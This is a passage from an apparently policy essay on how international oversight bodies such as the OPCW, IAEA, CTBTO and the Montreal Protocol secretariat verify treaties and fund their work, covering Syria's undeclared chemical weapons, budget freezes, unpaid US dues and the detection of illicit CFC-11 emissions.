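Chemical plants far outnumber nuclear ones, and many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may keep at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 contains ingredients with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make some inks as well as mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

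The convention also covers plants that make large quantities of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. Companies report production above certain thresholds to their government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW every year. The OPCW chooses which sites to visit and gives two to five days' notice for most commercial plants. Its inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Operators can restrict access to sensitive areas to protect trade secrets if they offer other evidence that nothing forbidden is happening there.

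The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 plants and 10 at Schedule 3 plants. The other 130, nearly two-thirds of the total, were at plants that make unlisted chemicals and have no obvious connection to weapons. The Director-General warned that the organisation might not complete its plan for 2026 because of travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries, none of which has to do with chemistry.

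The chemical industry largely supported the treaty. Manufacturers did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and their representatives advised the negotiators for years and helped shape inspection rules that their members could accept. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and American manufacturers told the Senate that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Vaynman and Volpe argue that wide commercial use makes a technology harder to inspect, but in this case it also gave the treaty a rich and well-connected supporter.

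Declared weapons are the easiest part of the job, since inspectors only have to watch a state destroy what it admits to having. Member states finished destroying their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, in July 2023. The OPCW verified the destruction, as its *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025) records. Japan is still destroying weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. By January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items, or 86%.

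### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria shows how much harder the work becomes when a government lies. It joined the convention in 2013, soon after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026), but the OPCW now thinks more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme.

Inspectors suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014 they reported 26 problems with it, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions, and by March 2026 they had resolved only seven. In 2021 the member states suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, but neither this nor the inspectors' work uncovered the missing weapons.

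Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. But when a team went to a military base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, Syrian officials said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard on 24 December.

In May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria, some of the same type as those used in the Ghouta attack. The new government's representative told the Security Council that the government had by then facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia, which had backed Assad, replied that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

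Syria later reported another production facility, according to ThePrint. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first declared chemical weapons it had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014. In July the Executive Council had adopted a decision on restoring Syria's rights, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), but under the 2021 suspension only the full Conference can restore them (OPCW, 2025).

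Syria's government changed between 2014 and 2026, while the chemistry of sarin stayed the same. Samples and interviews could show that Syria's declaration was wrong, but finding the bombs took documents and access that only a cooperative government would provide. Coe and Vaynman's model can account for this because the trade-off in it also depends on the state under inspection, and a dictator fighting a civil war has a lot to fear from inspectors. But that means technology alone does not decide what can be overseen.

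### Listening for nuclear tests

An underground nuclear explosion produces seismic waves that instruments thousands of kilometres away can record. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations measure ground tremors, others detect sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and the rest collect radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes it to the states that have signed the treaty.

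An early test of the network came in October 2006, when North Korea set off an explosion of less than a kiloton, far smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. More than twenty seismic stations recorded it, although the network was only a little over half finished. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the explosion. The seismic data gave the place and time of the explosion, and the xenon was evidence that it had been nuclear.

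The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including the United States, China and India, have not. Its members built the network anyway, partly because the treaty requires a verification system that is ready on the day it takes effect. The network is also useful already, because it supplies data to governments and tsunami warning centres.

A station also reveals very little about the country where it stands, which is what Coe and Vaynman's argument implies about a system that states pay for early. In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed the treaty, said it would keep paying for the sensors but not for preparations for on-site inspections. A government that wanted no monitoring at all would have stopped paying for both. The network might still miss a very small explosion, and without the right to visit a suspicious site, the organisation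 may be unable to settle what happened there.

### Verification as something governments pay for

Nuclear tests were not always easy to monitor. In the early 1960s, experts could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake at a distance. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in 1963, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered at most three.

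The United States had by then begun Vela Uniform, a research programme on this problem, which paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs. From 1976 an international group of scientists met in Geneva to work out how countries could share seismic data. They ran three large trials, and the last became the prototype for the treaty's network. So the test ban became verifiable after more than thirty years of government-funded research, much of it done before there was any treaty to verify.

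Money and practice have made other technologies easier to inspect as well. Several governments held trial inspections at chemical plants before they finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW opened its own centre for research, training and testing equipment in 2023. For the 1987 missile treaty, American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they could not accept such inspections at home. Their narrower replacement plan included a sensor at one Soviet factory that could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

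It is sometimes hard to say how much of the credit belongs to investment. A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer resembled space rockets. Both probably mattered, because satellites were still needed to photograph the silos.

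Governments are more likely to pay for verification research and trials if they already want an agreement, so a technology may be easy to inspect partly because powerful states wanted to inspect it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides have to be open to a deal in principle before anyone can work out how to enforce it. Vaynman's own later book gives domestic politics a large role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, the book argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible.

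The missile treaty supports this. Talks failed between 1980 and 1983 but succeeded between 1985 and 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet leadership decided that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Inspections had seemed so dangerous largely because the generals, who had something to hide, were assessing the danger.

Even with political will, some technologies are harder to inspect than others. A large underground explosion shakes the earth, so seismologists had a signal to work with from the start. A laboratory that grows a dangerous microbe may give off no signal detectable from abroad. But governments have never spent comparable sums on finding ways to inspect biology, so the lack of good methods is only weak evidence that none are possible.

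## The view that budget rules and unpaid dues are to blame

Some oversight bodies have the right to inspect and the backing of their leading members, and still run short of money. In November 2025 the United States called for the IAEA to have a strong mandate in Iran. Seven months later the agency had about two months of cash left because its biggest contributors had not paid.

A third view attributes the lack of resources to routine budget politics. Governments hold down spending on international organisations regardless of what each one does, and the largest contributors pay late or not at all. A body can therefore be underfunded even though nobody wants it to be weak.

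### The Geneva Group and zero growth

John Carlson and John Tilemann made this case in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, which The Korea Times published in September 2026. Tilemann is a former Australian diplomat who was chief of staff to two heads of the IAEA, so he probably has some sympathy for the agency. They begin in the 1960s, when international organisations were gaining members quickly and costing more as a result. The major contributors, mostly Western, began consulting each other on how to restrain these costs and became known as the Geneva Group.

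In the 1980s the group began to impose zero real growth on budgets across the UN system, and later zero nominal growth, regardless of each organisation's role. This suited the IAEA badly, because its workload depends partly on how much nuclear material the world has, which it cannot control. It was also gaining members and had to take on difficult inspections in Iraq and later in Iran.

Governments that disagree with the limit often accept it anyway. In May 2026 the EU's members said that repeated zero nominal growth budgets "entail real cuts" at the IAEA and could not continue without affecting its work. They expected safeguards to need more money because there is more material and there are more facilities to cover. They still supported the flat budget "in the spirit of consensus", according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026). Seeking consensus on a budget gives an advantage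 to the governments that want to spend least.

The OPCW had a similar decade. The US contribution was €14.766 million in both fiscal year 2019 and fiscal year 2020, and the US government planned to contribute the same amount in each of the next two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. In 2021 then Director-General Fernando Arias told the members that inflation had eroded the organisation's purchasing power for ten years and that it could no longer maintain its programmes on a flat budget. The members adopted a budget for 2022 and 2023 that allowed for some inflation, by 102 votes to 12 with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. So a majority can overrule the members who want zero growth if it is willing to hold a vote.

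### Five years of a flat budget

If the IAEA's regular budget stays at €442.1 million for five years while prices rise by 3% a year, the budget after *n* years will buy what 442.1 ÷ 1.03ⁿ million euros buys today.

| Years from now | Budget in cash | What it buys, at today's prices | Cash needed to keep up with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €442.1M | €442.1M | €442.1M |
| 1 | €442.1M | €429.2M | €455.4M |
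| 2 | €442.1M | €416.7M | €469.0M |
| 3 | €442.1M | €404.6M | €483.1M |
| 4 | €442.1M | €392.8M | €497.6M |
| 5 | €442.1M | €381.4M | €512.5M |

By the fifth year the agency has lost almost 14% of its purchasing power. Over the whole period it has lost about €186 million at today's prices, or five months of its budget. If inflation were 3.8%, the rate the IAEA used in its estimate for 2026 and 2027, the loss in the fifth year would be 17%.

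The loss is also hard to reverse. Members who wanted to restore the budget's original purchasing power in the fifth year would have to raise it by 16% at once, which would look extravagant to anyone who did not remember the earlier losses. Returning to zero real growth would not restore it, because that only protects the budget from further inflation.

All this assumes that the agency's workload stays the same. If it grew by 2% a year, the agency would have 22% less money per unit of work after five years.

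A secretariat can absorb one year of this fairly easily, by delaying a purchase or leaving a post empty. Some of the savings may be worthwhile. The EU's members praised the IAEA in June 2026 for finding efficiencies, including in staff benefits. But the agency can make each saving only once, so it has to find new ones as prices rise each year.

### Why donors prefer to pay separately

Governments that hold down the regular budgets of international organisations often fund the same organisations through voluntary contributions. Carlson and Tilemann describe how some governments insisted on low budgets regardless of what the work cost, then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. The United States has long been a major donor of this extrabudgetary funding to the IAEA, and China has become a significant one.

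These payments can be large. One US budget document, reproduced in OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, sets aside $95 million for the IAEA, separate from the account that pays US dues to the agency. That is about €83 million, equal to nearly a fifth of the agency's regular budget.

This appeals to the donor because it can choose the project, take credit for it at home and stop paying when it loses interest. An increase in the regular budget would commit the donor to paying a share of everything the members agree on, including projects it dislikes.

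The organisation's total income may not fall, but its members lose some control over how it is spent. Suppose inflation reduces the value of a regular budget from 100 to 86, and three donors add 14 for projects they choose. The total is still 100, but the members now decide together how to spend only 86 of it. The secretariat also has a reason to design projects that donors will like, and it cannot safely hire permanent staff with money that may stop next year.

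At the IAEA, this has affected nuclear security, the work of protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. In a May 2026 statement, the EU's members called this work "overly reliant" on extrabudgetary funding but also accepted another flat budget.

A government under inspection can also dismiss the findings more easily if its rivals chose and paid for the mission, even if the inspectors worked honestly.

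### The IAEA nearly runs out of cash

The IAEA has come close to running out of money before. In September 2023 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the board that members owed more than €200 million and that in a month he would be unable to pay salaries "or for the lights". The United States had let him use some money "in a creative way" to get through that month. He knew of only one similar crisis, in 1995, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*.

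The next crisis came two years later, in November 2025, when Grossi reported a serious cash shortage caused by late contributions. Every EU member had paid in full by then, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). In May 2026 the agency's members still owed €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of that year's assessed contributions. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase in unpaid contributions "unprecedented". The agency had still used 99.8% of its 2025 regular budget. It had presumably covered part of the gap with cash in hand and late payments of earlier years' dues, which would have left less for 2026.

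When the board met on 8 June 2026, more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid for the current year. Grossi told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August.

The secretariat had proposed enlarging the working capital fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €36.8 million, which would cover one month. The unpaid contributions for 2025 alone were more than three times as large. The EU's members supported the proposal but expected to discuss the details in 2027, so it could not have helped in August.

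A reserve of this kind can cover contributions that are a few weeks late, but it cannot replace contributions that never come, and someone has to refill it once the secretariat has spent it. Members finance the fund with advances, which according to the IAEA are due on the same terms as their contributions, within thirty days of the bill or on 1 January, whichever is later. States that do not pay their contributions may not pay their advances either. A much larger reserve might even encourage late payment, because the big debtors could wait longer before anyone noticed the effects.

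The IAEA did not close in August. Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports that its General Conference opened in Vienna on 14 September. Its inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that in November the agency told its members it was ready to resume its other work in Iran at short notice.

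It is not clear whether late payments, savings or some special arrangement kept the agency running. Carlson and Tilemann still described the crisis as "ongoing" in September. They point out that even when the money eventually arrives, the uncertainty forces the agency to reschedule activities and sometimes cancel them. Warnings of closure may also become less persuasive each time the agency survives.

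### The OPCW stops its operations

In July 2026 the OPCW's financial advisers called its position "precarious" and warned that it might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections, for the first time, as early as mid-August. In late September the chemical weapons expert Gregory Koblentz and 18 others wrote to the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, pointing out that the United States had not paid the $17 million it owed for the year under a budget it had voted for in 2025 (letter reprinted in Erath, 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*).

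The timing was bad for the work in Syria. By the time of the letter, just over half of the weapons that inspectors had confirmed in May were gone, and teams were still searching for more. In mid-October the OPCW's new Director-General, the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior, travelled to Damascus (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

On Friday 20 November the OPCW announced that Germany had given €1.4 million for its work in Syria (Hadawe, 2026, *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*). Late that day, Dallafior emailed the staff that the financial problem had become "particularly acute" because the largest contributor had not paid in full. Work on destroying the Syrian munitions might have to pause (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). An organization cannot easily use money given for a single mission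 to pay for the staff and offices that every mission needs.

Denmark had given more than €800,000 earlier in the month, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. The two gifts together come to about 11% of the missing money.

Dallafior told members meeting in The Hague on 23 November that about €20 million of the contributions for 2026 had not arrived. This was nearly a quarter of the budget and more than twice the organisation's target for its reserve. She had ordered every unit of the secretariat to pause operations from 1 December while she assessed the situation and revised the plans for 2027, according to RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026). If members did not pay very soon, a wider halt would follow in January, according to Lenta.ru's *Организации по запрещению химического оружия стало не хватать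 денег на работу* (2026).

If the United States still owed the whole $17 million in November, its debt made up about three-quarters of the gap. Other members owed the rest, which alone would have been a problem for the reserve but probably not a reason to stop work.

Three years earlier, in 2023, the United States urged OPCW members in arrears to pay what they owed so that they could vote again, and it lobbied states that usually missed the annual conference to attend, according to the U.S. State Department (2024).

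### Shortages across the UN system

The United States has also stopped paying many other organisations. A UN spokesman confirmed that it paid none of its UN dues in 2025, according to CGTN (2026). By 30 April 2026, members owed $2.8 billion to the UN's regular budget, including $2.04 billion owed by the United States and $429 million by China. The UN, like the IAEA, expected its cash to last until mid-August.

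Many governments pay their dues late, but few let their debts accumulate as the United States has. The World Trade Organization planned to cut its spending by about 10% after the United States fell into arrears, according to Reuters' *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) shows that neither the United States nor Britain had paid anything for 2026 by the end of August. Britain owed nothing from earlier years, but the United States owed $90 million and €58 million (FAO bills in both currencies) from 2025 and before.

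One of the UN's rules makes its shortage of money worse. The secretariat must return unspent money to members by reducing their future bills, even if it never received that money. Suppose an organisation has a budget of €100 million and a member with a 20% share never pays. In the first year, the secretariat collects and spends €80 million. It must then treat the missing €20 million as unspent and deduct it from the next year's bills, so it asks for €80 million and collects €64 million. By the same process, it collects about €51 million in the third year, although members have approved the same budget every year.

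The UN's debtors usually pay something eventually, so its income does not fall this fast. Even so, its management chief, Catherine Pollard, told members that the rule would require the UN to return about $1.3 billion in 2027 that it had never collected. The United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026) reports her appeal to change the rule. Reuters reports that Tatiana Valovaya, who heads the UN's Geneva office, has called it "bizarre".

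### Why losing a vote does little to a large payer

The usual penalty for not paying is the loss of a vote once a member owes about two years of contributions. Because this limit is proportional to each member's dues, a large payer can leave a much bigger gap in the organisation's budget before losing its vote. A country that pays 0.001% of the OPCW's budget can lose its vote over less than €1,700. The United States can owe almost $34 million, over a third of a year's budget, before losing its vote. A large payer can also keep its vote indefinitely by paying just enough to stay below the limit.

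In the UN, the penalty applies only to the General Assembly, so the United States would keep its seat and veto in the Security Council. Brett Schaefer, who served on the UN committee that works out members' shares, considers the penalty mainly symbolic. General Assembly votes are rarely close, and he could point to only a few decided by one vote, such as an 80–79 vote on human cloning in 2003, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026).

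In August the US government told Congress that it would pay the UN $725 million, roughly one year of its regular dues. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters (2026) that without further payments the United States would probably lose its General Assembly vote in January 2027, although the UN can allow a grace period.

The penalty is more serious at the IAEA, because a member loses its vote in the governing bodies that decide how to respond to countries such as Iran. Carlson and Tilemann think this has been enough to deter prolonged default. Members still delay payment for shorter periods, though, and the agency can run out of money long before two years have passed.

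An organisation could start its penalties earlier. Olivia Le Poidevin reports that the World Trade Organization puts members in a first category of arrears after one year. The United States is in that category, so an earlier penalty has not been enough to make it pay there either. Any penalty severe enough to sway a large contributor might also make it leave, and the organisation would then lose its money permanently.

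### The contributors' defence

Large contributors to the UN can reasonably complain that they pay far more than other members but, like them, have only one vote each. The United States and China together pay 42% of the regular budget. Schaefer argues that many of the countries voting on budgets have little "financial skin in the game". A majority could approve new programmes every year and leave governments that had voted against them to pay most of the cost.

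Those governments have to justify the spending at home, too. In her *Statement to the 101st Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2022), the British representative, Roper, accepted that council members had to provide "an adequate budget" but mentioned the economic difficulties they faced. Pressure from contributors can lead to savings. The UN cut its 2026 budget by about 9% and moved more than 2,000 jobs out of expensive cities such as New York and Geneva. Some of this was overdue, and a secretariat with plenty of money might never have done it.

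This argument justifies scrutiny, but it only weakly supports applying the same limit to every organisation. Governments could raise the budget of an agency whose work was growing and hold another's flat. Carlson and Tilemann propose something similar, and say that zero growth "achieved a very limited purpose".

The defence also does not justify refusing to fund a budget after agreeing to it. A member that thinks the OPCW costs too much can argue for a smaller budget and vote against a larger one, but the United States voted for the 2026 budget. Countries such as Japan, South Korea and Australia pay the IAEA in full and on time and still gain nothing from their reliability, because the agency is short of money anyway.

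### Neglect or control

States can withhold money to control an organisation, as the American threat to the OPCW during the campaign against Bustani showed. In April 2026 the United States told the UN that it would not release the billions it owed unless the UN cut costs and limited China's influence. It has also listed about $153 million in "policy-based withholdings" from the UN, including money for the Human Rights Council, which it accuses of bias against Israel. Carlson and Tilemann call the American and Chinese payment delays at the IAEA "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's priorities.

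No comparable public demands seem to be behind the missing payments to the OPCW and the IAEA, and withholding money is not much use as a threat if the target does not know what would satisfy it. According to Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, the State Department has even said that two leading nonproliferation agencies directly advance American security, although Washington was reportedly limiting their funds. Erath thinks the OPCW was caught up in a general scepticism about international organisations.

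That seems the most likely explanation. The Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* mentions that President Trump ordered a review of American treaties and funding for international organisations in early 2025. In January 2026 he withdrew the country from dozens of UN bodies. The unpaid bills at the trade and food organisations fit the same pattern. That explanation would also account for why the United States failed to pay the IAEA even though it was worried about Iran.

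But neglect is also a choice about priorities. The American contribution to the OPCW is tiny beside the country's defence spending, and the administration has shown that it can make exceptions. In August 2026 it planned to pay $125 million towards UN peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo while leaving most of its other peacekeeping dues unpaid. It could have made an exception for chemical weapons inspectors too. Someone who thinks powerful states prefer weak oversight would say that these states can weaken a body without attacking it, by not caring much whether it keeps working.

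Secretariats may also become more cautious without any explicit threat. A Director-General who has just paused operations because one government did not pay will probably hesitate to contradict that government. Unpaid dues can therefore give a large contributor influence it did not seek.

Budget politics explains much less about the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit and the CTBTO, which mainly lack legal power. Unpaid dues nearly closed the unit in 2017, but it would have had no right to inspect even if every member state had paid in full.

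## The view that a small secretariat can be enough

The Montreal Protocol has a secretariat with seventeen posts, and its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. People who consider a secretariat's size a poor measure of a treaty's strength often cite this example first. They agree that someone has to check compliance and give states a reason to comply, but say the secretariat doesn't have to do either.

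### The ozone treaty's small office

The Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi has nine professional and eight support posts, according to its *Proposed budgets for 2026 and 2027 of the Trust Fund* (2025). Almost half of the $6.05 million flat budget it proposed for 2026 was for meetings and delegates' travel, and about a third was for salaries. The parties approved slightly less for 2027, $5.77 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

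The office can be this small partly because outside experts do the science. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page by the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, says hundreds of experts contribute to the regular assessments of the ozone layer. Inside the secretariat, one officer has done most of the scientific work. In 2025 the office called this "unsustainable" and asked for a second scientist, so even here the staff may be a little too small.

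A small office is also cheap to keep solvent. The Ozone Secretariat expected to have $4.8 million in cash at the end of 2025, enough to cover more than nine months of spending, while the OPCW aims to hold a reserve that covers five or six weeks. The $17 million that the United States owed the OPCW in September 2026 would fund the ozone office for almost three years.

### Substitutes, trade limits and money

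Every year each party reports how much of each controlled chemical it has produced, imported and exported. Its consumption is production plus imports minus exports. If a party exceeds its limit, a committee of ten parties usually asks it for a plan to get back under the limit. The secretariat has no right to inspect factories.

Rich countries had good reasons to comply anyway. A few chemical companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying gases, and they could expect to sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. That year the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion up to 2165 and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have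 been about $1.4 trillion.

The protocol also bans trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, so those countries lost more suppliers and customers as membership grew. The protocol now has 198 parties. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extends it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in cooling equipment but are powerful greenhouse gases. By November 2026, 176 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The amendment's ban on trade with countries that haven't ratified it starts only in 2033, so the remaining 22 have little to lose by waiting.

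Developing countries took more persuading. China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment that will save it $500,000, for example, the fund can pay the remaining $1.5 million. The fund has its own secretariat in Montreal. By October 2026 it had approved $174.5 million for HFC plans in 91 countries, and almost all parties had met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

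The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029. That is about $232 million a year, or 40 times the budget of the office in Nairobi. The secretariat's budget is therefore only a small part of the cost of running the treaty.

The fund is also short of money. The new sum of $695 million is 28% below the record $965 million for 2024 to 2026 cited in Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024). According to allAfrica, the treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, so the agreement covers roughly half of the need. But $335 million of the new sum is unspent money from earlier years, which suggests that a lack of money was not the only thing slowing the work.

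### The unexpected CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol required every country to end almost all CFC production by 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably still making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam.

Montzka and colleagues calculated CFC-11 emissions from how quickly the amount in the air was falling. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. In round numbers, if the air holds 5.2 million tonnes, it loses 104,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, new emissions must have replaced the other 54,000. If it falls by only 37,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 67,000. They found that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

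Old foam and refrigerators also leak CFC-11, but the scientists thought leaks could not explain such an increase. Their measurements pointed to eastern Asia. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper than the alternatives. The next year, another team used data from monitoring stations on a Korean island and a Japanese island to trace much of the increase to two provinces in eastern China.

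The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. NOAA says that scientists found the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions, and that the same illegal production may also have released some CFC-12, a related gas. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's CFC-12 emissions have been falling too.

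This is strong evidence that cheating on a treaty can be detected even if the treaty has no inspectors of its own. The national reports showed nothing wrong, and the secretariat could not check them. But the increase was discovered about six years after it began, and the scientists were lucky that two good stations were downwind of the factories. If the factories had been in much of Africa, South America or the Middle East, the scientists would have had far less data.

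China's government also had little reason to protect the cheats, which were private companies using a chemical that had legal substitutes. The Multilateral Fund had also agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. Measurements from abroad might have achieved much less if the government had ordered the production.

### American and Soviet inspectors

Two rival governments can do without a secretariat if they inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. They posted inspectors at each other's factories, visited bases at short notice and watched the missiles being destroyed.

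The work still needed a large staff, but national governments employed them. The United States created an On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988, which trained inspectors, organised their visits and escorted Soviet inspectors around American sites (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Governments did much of the remaining monitoring by satellite. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid states from interfering with each other's satellites and similar equipment, all in bilateral treaties.

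Inspection rights under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and made its own accusations about American missile defences in Europe. A joint commission could discuss the dispute but had no power to settle it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. A neutral inspectorate could have given other governments a finding that did not come from American intelligence, though it might not have changed Russia's behaviour.

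New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which no satellite can do. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both promised to respect the limits, but neither could fully check that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026.

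Mutual inspection worked very well while both governments wanted it, but either could end it in a day. That is a risk to consider in any proposal for the United States and China to inspect each other's AI. A state can also shut out international inspectors, but its refusal does not end their work elsewhere.

### Export-control groups

Some governments limit the spread of dangerous technology by agreeing on what they will not sell. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. It has no secretariat, and Japan's mission in Vienna handles its paperwork. Australia's foreign ministry does the same for the Australia Group, which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, has a small secretariat in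 Vienna.

The members of these groups agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each then writes the lists into its own law. National licensing offices decide on each sale, and customs officers look for smuggling. When one member refuses a licence, it can warn the others not to make the same sale.

This arrangement is cheap because governments already employ the people who do the work. But the groups decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues mention accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar lists. Several members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, have responded outside the group by adopting similar controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

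Export controls also reveal little about what a buyer does with the goods after delivery. The Nuclear Suppliers Group leaves that monitoring to the IAEA, the largest oversight body, by requiring most buyers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The group's lack of staff is therefore weak evidence that nuclear oversight can be done cheaply.

### Help or punishment

Scholars disagree about why states keep treaties, and so about what an oversight body is for. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two lawyers who had served in the US government, argued that states usually intend to keep the agreements they sign. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. They preferred to manage breaches through reporting, negotiation and practical help, because sanctions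 are expensive and governments seldom impose them.

The ozone treaty is a good example. In 1995 Russia, whose economy had collapsed, said it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties negotiated a new timetable, donors paid to close the factories, and Russian production stopped by the end of 2000.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high because most treaties require little. States prefer to sign agreements that fit what they already planned to do. Downs and his co-authors measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

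A calculation illustrates their argument. Suppose a state gains *G* by cheating and loses *L* if caught, and the chance of getting caught is *p*. The state should expect a net loss from cheating if *G* is less than *pL*. In a shallow treaty *G* might be 4, so with a 50% chance of detection, any loss above 8 is enough to deter cheating. In a deep treaty *G* might be 40, and with the same chance of detection the loss would have to exceed 80.

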